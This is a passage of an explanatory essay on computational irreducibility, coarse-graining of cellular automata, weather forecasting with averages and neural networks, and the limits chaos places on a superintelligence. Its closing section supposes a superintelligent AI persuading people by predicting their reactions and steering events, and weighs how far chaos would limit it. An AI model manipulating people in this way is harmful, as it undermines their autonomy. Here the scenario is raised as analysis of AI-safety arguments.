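Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, raised the energy penalty for each marker by a small amount ε. In the table's units, an ε of 10⁻¹⁹ outweighs the bonus of every segment with six or more particles. Only computations that halt within shorter segments can then affect the gap, and a computer can check them all, so the question becomes decidable.

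Their theorem covers only one change to one construction. Other small changes may leave the question undecidable, and nobody knows whether the two-dimensional version is equally fragile. That version strengthens its energy differences with a rigid pattern that repeats at larger and larger scales, and Castilla-Castellano and Lucia doubt that a comparably simple change could disrupt the pattern.

### Do infinite models matter?

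Physicists disagree about what these theorems mean when every experiment is finite. In interviews with Quanta Magazine, David Wolpert called the undecidability results profound but said that they "ultimately have no implications for humans". Karl Svozil, a retired physicist in Vienna, objected that perfect knowledge of a state does not exist "because you cannot touch it". Moore replied that it is "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. Others argue that infinite models are indispensable. Climate scientists, for example, have to treat the ocean as a continuous fluid because nobody can follow each of its molecules.

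Wolpert and Svozil are right that every long-run question about a finite deterministic system is decidable once we fix the system and its possible states. But the ring of 300 cells shows that we may still be unable to get the answers in practice.

The ocean example shows that physicists need infinite models, but it doesn't show that everything true of the model is true of the water. A continuous fluid is a good approximation for currents because they hardly depend on what happens at the scale of molecules, whereas the computing fluids do depend on that scale. In a basin a kilometre wide, specifying a particle's position to a billionth of a metre takes only about 25 digits in base three, and at that scale water is no longer a continuous fluid.

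Physicists often measure or simulate samples of increasing size to infer how a very large one would behave. Infinite models matter more in practice for this kind of extrapolation, because the theorems about thermalisation and the spectral gap imply that there is no general rule for deciding when the samples are large enough.

Computers are finite too, and the halting problem still has consequences for them. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power 69 billion possible memory states, so in principle we could decide whether any program on it would ever stop, but there are too many states for this to be useful in practice. Even if we ask only whether a program stops within T steps, there is no general shortcut to running it, since no method can answer that for every program in far fewer than T steps.

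## What can still be predicted, and would a more intelligent predictor do better?

Forecasters rarely need the exact state of a system. An engineer, for example, needs to know the pressure in a boiler, not the path of each steam molecule. Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with a simpler one that keeps only selected large-scale information. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested whether coarse-graining can make apparently irreducible systems predictable. They found simpler descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata. Some of these descriptions are useful, but others contain almost no information about the original system.

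### Simplifying before or after simulating

Israeli and Goldenfeld divided a row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single coarse cell. A projection P gives the coarse cell's value for each possible block. They then looked for a second automaton, B, that could update the coarse row without using the original cells. If A is the original rule, B has to satisfy

P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x)) for every starting row x.

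On the left, we run A for N steps and then simplify the result. On the right, we simplify the starting row and then run B for one step. If the two always agree, they also agree after any number of repetitions, so anyone who needs only the coarse row can throw away the details at the start. B has 1/N as many cells to update and takes 1/N as many steps, which cuts the work by a factor of N², and by far more if B has a shortcut.

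Under this condition, any two sets of three neighbouring blocks with the same coarse values must lead to the same coarse value N steps later, even if their cells differ, so a single counterexample rules out the projection.

No recipe produces a projection that works, so Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search for one. There are 2ᴺ possible blocks of N cells, and each can become either 0 or 1, which gives 2^(2ᴺ) projections. Two are useless because they give every block the same value. That leaves 14 projections for blocks of two cells, 254 for blocks of three and 65,534 for blocks of four. They could not check every projection for blocks larger than four.

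For larger blocks they used another search, which allows more than two coarse values and is designed to lose as little information as possible. It starts by treating two blocks as equivalent. If this breaks the condition, the search merges the blocks that caused the conflict and continues until the condition holds or all the blocks have merged.

The 240 successes include rules from all four of Wolfram's classes. Coarse-graining never turned a simple rule into a complicated one.

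### How rule 146 becomes rule 128

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 if the three-cell pattern centred on it is 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. Rule 128 is much simpler, since a cell becomes 1 only if the pattern is 111. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that rule 128 describes rule 146 exactly if we group the cells into blocks of three and replace each 111 block with 1 and every other block with 0.

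We can check this on a row of fifteen cells. Each new row is two cells shorter than the previous row, because the cell at each end would depend on a cell outside the previous row.

```
          rule 146                coarse row
step 0    101 111 111 111 001     0 1 1 1 0
step 1     00 111 111 110 11
step 2      1 011 111 100 0
step 3        001 111 010           0 1 0
```

Applying rule 128 once to 01110 gives 010 for the three middle cells, the same result as running rule 146 for three steps and then simplifying.

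This always works because rule 146 can produce three or more adjacent 1s only from a run of 1s that is two cells longer. The patterns 001 and 100 also produce 1s, but at most two adjacent ones, from the four cells 1001. A block that is 111 after three steps must therefore have come from five 1s, which came from seven, which came from nine. Those nine cells are the block itself and its two neighbours, so all three coarse cells must have been 1.

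Rule 128 can be predicted without simulating every step, because a coarse cell is 1 after t steps exactly when it and the t cells on each side all started as 1. To find out whether a block under rule 146 will be 111 after 3,000 steps, we only have to check whether the 6,003 starting cells centered on the block are all 1.

This forecast is always correct but seldom informative. In a random starting row, one block in eight is 111. After three steps the proportion falls to one in 512, and after thirty steps to about one in 10¹⁹. The coarse row is soon almost all 0s, while the original row may still be full of complicated patterns.

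The details this projection discards can have large effects. In their fuller paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a few starting cells without changing the coarse row. Under rule 146, the difference spread over a growing region. Rule 128 still gave the right coarse row because the projection hides all those differences.

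They also found coarse-grainings of rule 146 that discard only details which soon stop mattering. With blocks of six cells, they could merge only two pairs of blocks, leaving 62 of 64 coarse values. With blocks of eleven, they could eliminate 652 of 2,048 values. These descriptions preserve the long-term behaviour, but they are nearly as complicated as the original.

Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which each 1 is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. It can be coarse-grained by counting the cars in each block of two cells, which gives three values that roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. A three-valued automaton then predicts how the jams move without following individual cars.

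### A trivial summary of rule 110

Rule 110 is universal and has no shortcut that works for every starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld nevertheless reduced it to rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 in one step. They grouped the cells into blocks of five, then replaced each 01010 block with 1 and all other blocks with 0.

This works because rule 110 can never produce 01010. The rule gives 0 only for the patterns 111, 100 and 000. Trying the possible overlaps shows that a 1 with a 0 on each side can come only from the five cells 11100. The block 01010 contains two such 1s, two places apart, so the previous row would have to contain two overlapping copies of 11100. In the cell between the two 1s, the first copy has a 0 and the second has a 1, so no row can produce the block.

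The coarse description therefore correctly predicts that 01010 will never appear after the start, but it gives no information about how the structures in rule 110 move and collide. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, point out that every reduction to rule 0 is of this kind. Such a reduction exists exactly when some block can never occur after N steps.

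Israeli and Goldenfeld call the example trivial, but later accounts sometimes omit this. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) describes the result as turning rule 110 into "a much simpler predictable system", and infers that a predictive theory may simply depend on finding the right level of description.

A better example is Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik's universal automaton, which has fourteen cell values. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in the unused entries of its rule table so that a cell keeps its value in those cases. They could then reduce it to an automaton with four values in which nothing ever changes. The coarse row shows where three types of permanent structure are, but leaves out everything that happens between them.

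A universal system with an informative summary is also easy to construct. Suppose each cell holds two separate values, one following rule 110 and the other following rule 128. Ignoring the first value leaves the predictable pattern of rule 128, but doesn't help predict the outcome of rule 110's computation.

Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, because physicists usually ask coarse questions. Their results show that an irreducible system can have predictable features, but we have to check separately for each system and question whether those features are the ones we care about.

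### Why rule 30 resists

The sixteen rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or 0 and 1 exchanged. Rule 154 is among them even though it belongs to class 2 and so is not complicated.

They suspected that a bigger computer would eventually succeed, because the table for updating blocks is far from random. It becomes enormous as N grows, but a short program can always generate it from the original rule. With blocks of only two cells, they could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules, compared with only about one in sixteen million randomly chosen four-valued automata, which have tables of the same size. In further experiments, automata with more regular tables were more likely to have a coarse-graining.

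This trend is weaker evidence for the sixteen exceptions than it looks. Many of the coarse-grainings in these experiments were reductions to rule 0, which require a block that can never occur. Under rule 30 every block can occur, because we can always construct a predecessor for it by working from right to left. The same is true of the other fifteen rules, though for some of them we work from left to right. So none of the sixteen can be reduced to rule 0, whatever the block size.

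Song and Grochow extended the search for coarse-grainings between elementary rules to blocks of seven cells. Checking every projection would have taken about 10²⁷ years, so their program abandoned a partial projection as soon as it broke the condition for a coarse-graining. They found 56 new coarse-grainings with blocks of five or six cells and no new ones with blocks of seven. The sixteen rules remained unsolved, and no known method can show that a rule has no coarse-graining for any block size.

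### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems have predictable features. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), he calls them pockets of computational reducibility and says every irreducible system has infinitely many of them. In his view, science is possible because scientists mostly study these pockets.

Rule 110 shows that a system can have many pockets of reducibility that are of little use. Israeli and Goldenfeld found new impossible blocks at every size they examined, including ones that contain no smaller impossible block. Each gives a correct prediction about all later rows, but even a long list of them would not let us predict the outcome of a collision. Wolfram acknowledges that it is unclear how significant the pockets will be for things we care about.

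*Mastering Uncertainty* attributes irreducibility to a failure to find the right variables, and cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's work in support. But variables that suit one question may be useless for another, and a search may find none, as with rule 30. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) treats coarse-graining as lossy compression and gives a more careful test, which is whether a few large-scale quantities can describe the phenomena of interest within a chosen tolerance. The reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 fails this test for almost any purpose.

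*Mastering Uncertainty* is more convincing about sudden changes, such as the collapse of an ecosystem. As a system approaches a threshold, it often recovers more slowly from small shocks, and its fluctuations grow. These signs can show that a change is close, but not the day it will happen.

### Predicting averages instead of paths

We can forecast the pressure of a gas accurately without following the trajectory of any molecule. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. If each is equally likely to be in either half of the container, the number in one half will typically differ from the average by about 8 × 10¹⁰, or less than one part in a hundred billion. The pressure is therefore practically the same on both sides. If we slowly squeeze the air into half the space at a constant temperature, the gas law predicts that its pressure will double.

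We can also predict rule 30's statistics exactly if we choose the starting cells by tossing a fair coin. Any stretch of k cells has exactly four possible predecessors of k + 2 cells, since we can choose two of those cells freely and the rule then determines the others. All 2ᵏ⁺² possible predecessors are equally likely, so the stretch has a probability of 4/2ᵏ⁺² = 1/2ᵏ. The same argument works at every later step, so every pattern of a given length will still be equally likely after a million steps, whether or not rule 30 has a shortcut for finding a particular cell.

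Averaging helps less with the weather, because small disturbances can grow until they change the path of a storm. But *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that after about ten days, climate averages from past records predict the weather better than detailed simulations do.

A detailed model can do worse than a plain average. Suppose temperatures at a certain time of year typically differ from the average by 4 °C. Someone who always forecasts the average will have a typical error of 4 °C. A simulation that has lost track of the real weather still produces realistic warm and cold spells, but at the wrong times. Its errors combine its own variation with the weather's, so its typical error is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 °C.

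Forecasters can avoid much of this penalty by averaging many simulations that start from slightly different states. Where the simulations disagree, their average moves towards the climate average. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites earlier work in which such forecasts kept some skill for up to about 23 days.

Statistical prediction has limits too. Heninger and Johnson note that a chaotic system's statistics may change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. In those cases, past averages can be a poor guide to the future.

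### Learned weather models

A more intelligent predictor can find regularities that others have missed. Neural networks have already done this in weather forecasting. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on records from 1979 to 2015, forecasts in six-hour steps, while conventional models advance by minutes.

For each starting date, Vonich and Hakim's schedule required about 575 runs of a small version of GraphCast, each covering 2 to 32 days. After each run, they calculated how to adjust the starting state to reduce the error. All this took about four hours on one graphics processor, or about 25 seconds per run.

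Adjusting the starting states in this way produced forecasts for 2020 that remained useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33. The usual estimate of the limit is about two weeks. But finding these starting states required knowing the later weather, so nobody could have made the forecasts at the time. Similarly adjusted states reduced another model's errors by at most 21 per cent, compared with 86 per cent after ten days in GraphCast, so some of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own faults. GraphCast's grid is also too coarse to show individual thunderstorms.

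GraphCast saves a great deal of computation, but it still has to predict the intervening weather step by step. A 30-day forecast takes 120 steps, and a 60-day forecast takes 240.

A more intelligent predictor cannot find a shortcut that does not exist. The time hierarchy theorem applies to every program, including a trained neural network. For rule 30, however, nobody knows whether a shortcut exists, and past failures to find one are only weak evidence that there is none. OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis shows that experts can miss a faster algorithm for decades.

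### Neural networks and cellular automata

*Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) tested whether transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, could learn to skip steps. Given ten successive rows produced by an unfamiliar rule, they predicted 96 per cent of the cells in the next row correctly, but only 80 per cent when they had to skip a row and less than 75 per cent when they had to skip two. With a different training method, predicting one, two, three and four steps ahead took about 2, 4, 7 and 10 layers. The networks seemed to be learning the rule and applying it repeatedly, rather than finding a shortcut.

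Wolfram ran a larger test for *Can AI Solve Science?*. He trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton. It predicted the simple parts of the pattern well but got the details of the complicated parts wrong. Another network, trained to predict the paths of three bodies under gravity, also did well only when the paths were fairly simple. Wolfram regards this as further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible.

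His first example in the same essay shows why that inference is weak. He trained a small network on the motion of a weight on a spring, and it failed to predict how the motion would continue, even though a simple formula gives the weight's position at any time. A network can therefore fail to find a shortcut even when a simple one exists.

Wolfram firmly rejects the idea that AI can solve all of science, because an AI is also a computation and cannot skip the steps of an irreducible system. That argument does not depend on how well his networks performed. He also expected irreducibility to limit how much AI could help at the frontiers of mathematics. He underestimated AI's usefulness in mathematics, since in 2026 an OpenAI system proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, and Levent Alpöge used an AI model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He had allowed that better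 AI might change his broader conclusions.

### Superintelligence and chaos

Heninger and Johnson consider a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that chaos would prevent it from making many long-range predictions. As in the pinball example, each gain in measurement precision would extend its forecasts only a little, and quantum uncertainty would eventually prevent further improvement.

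This argument is about knowledge of the starting state, not the amount of computation. It applies even to the cat map, which has an excellent shortcut, and would still hold if no system were irreducible.

Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, so even a superintelligence might be unable to predict exactly how someone will react to a message. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) adds that a simulated brain might stop matching the real one within about a second. But nobody knows how much this chaos affects behaviour, and a persuader does not need to predict every neuron. Advertisers, for example, can succeed by knowing how people usually respond.

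Critics reply that an intelligent agent can steer towards situations it can predict and correct small errors before they grow. If a pinball's error grows fivefold at each bounce, an uncertainty of 0.1 millimetres would grow to about 1.6 metres after six bounces on a large enough table. A controller that could measure and correct the ball's path after every bounce would keep the error to about half a millimetre.

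AI Impacts concedes part of this point, noting that an AI could play better than a human by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table. Control still depends on frequent measurements and a way to act on them. An AI would still be unable to plan a long chain of events set off by one remark if it had no chance to intervene later. It would also be unable to make long-range forecasts of solar storms, because no one can control the turbulence in the Sun's atmosphere.
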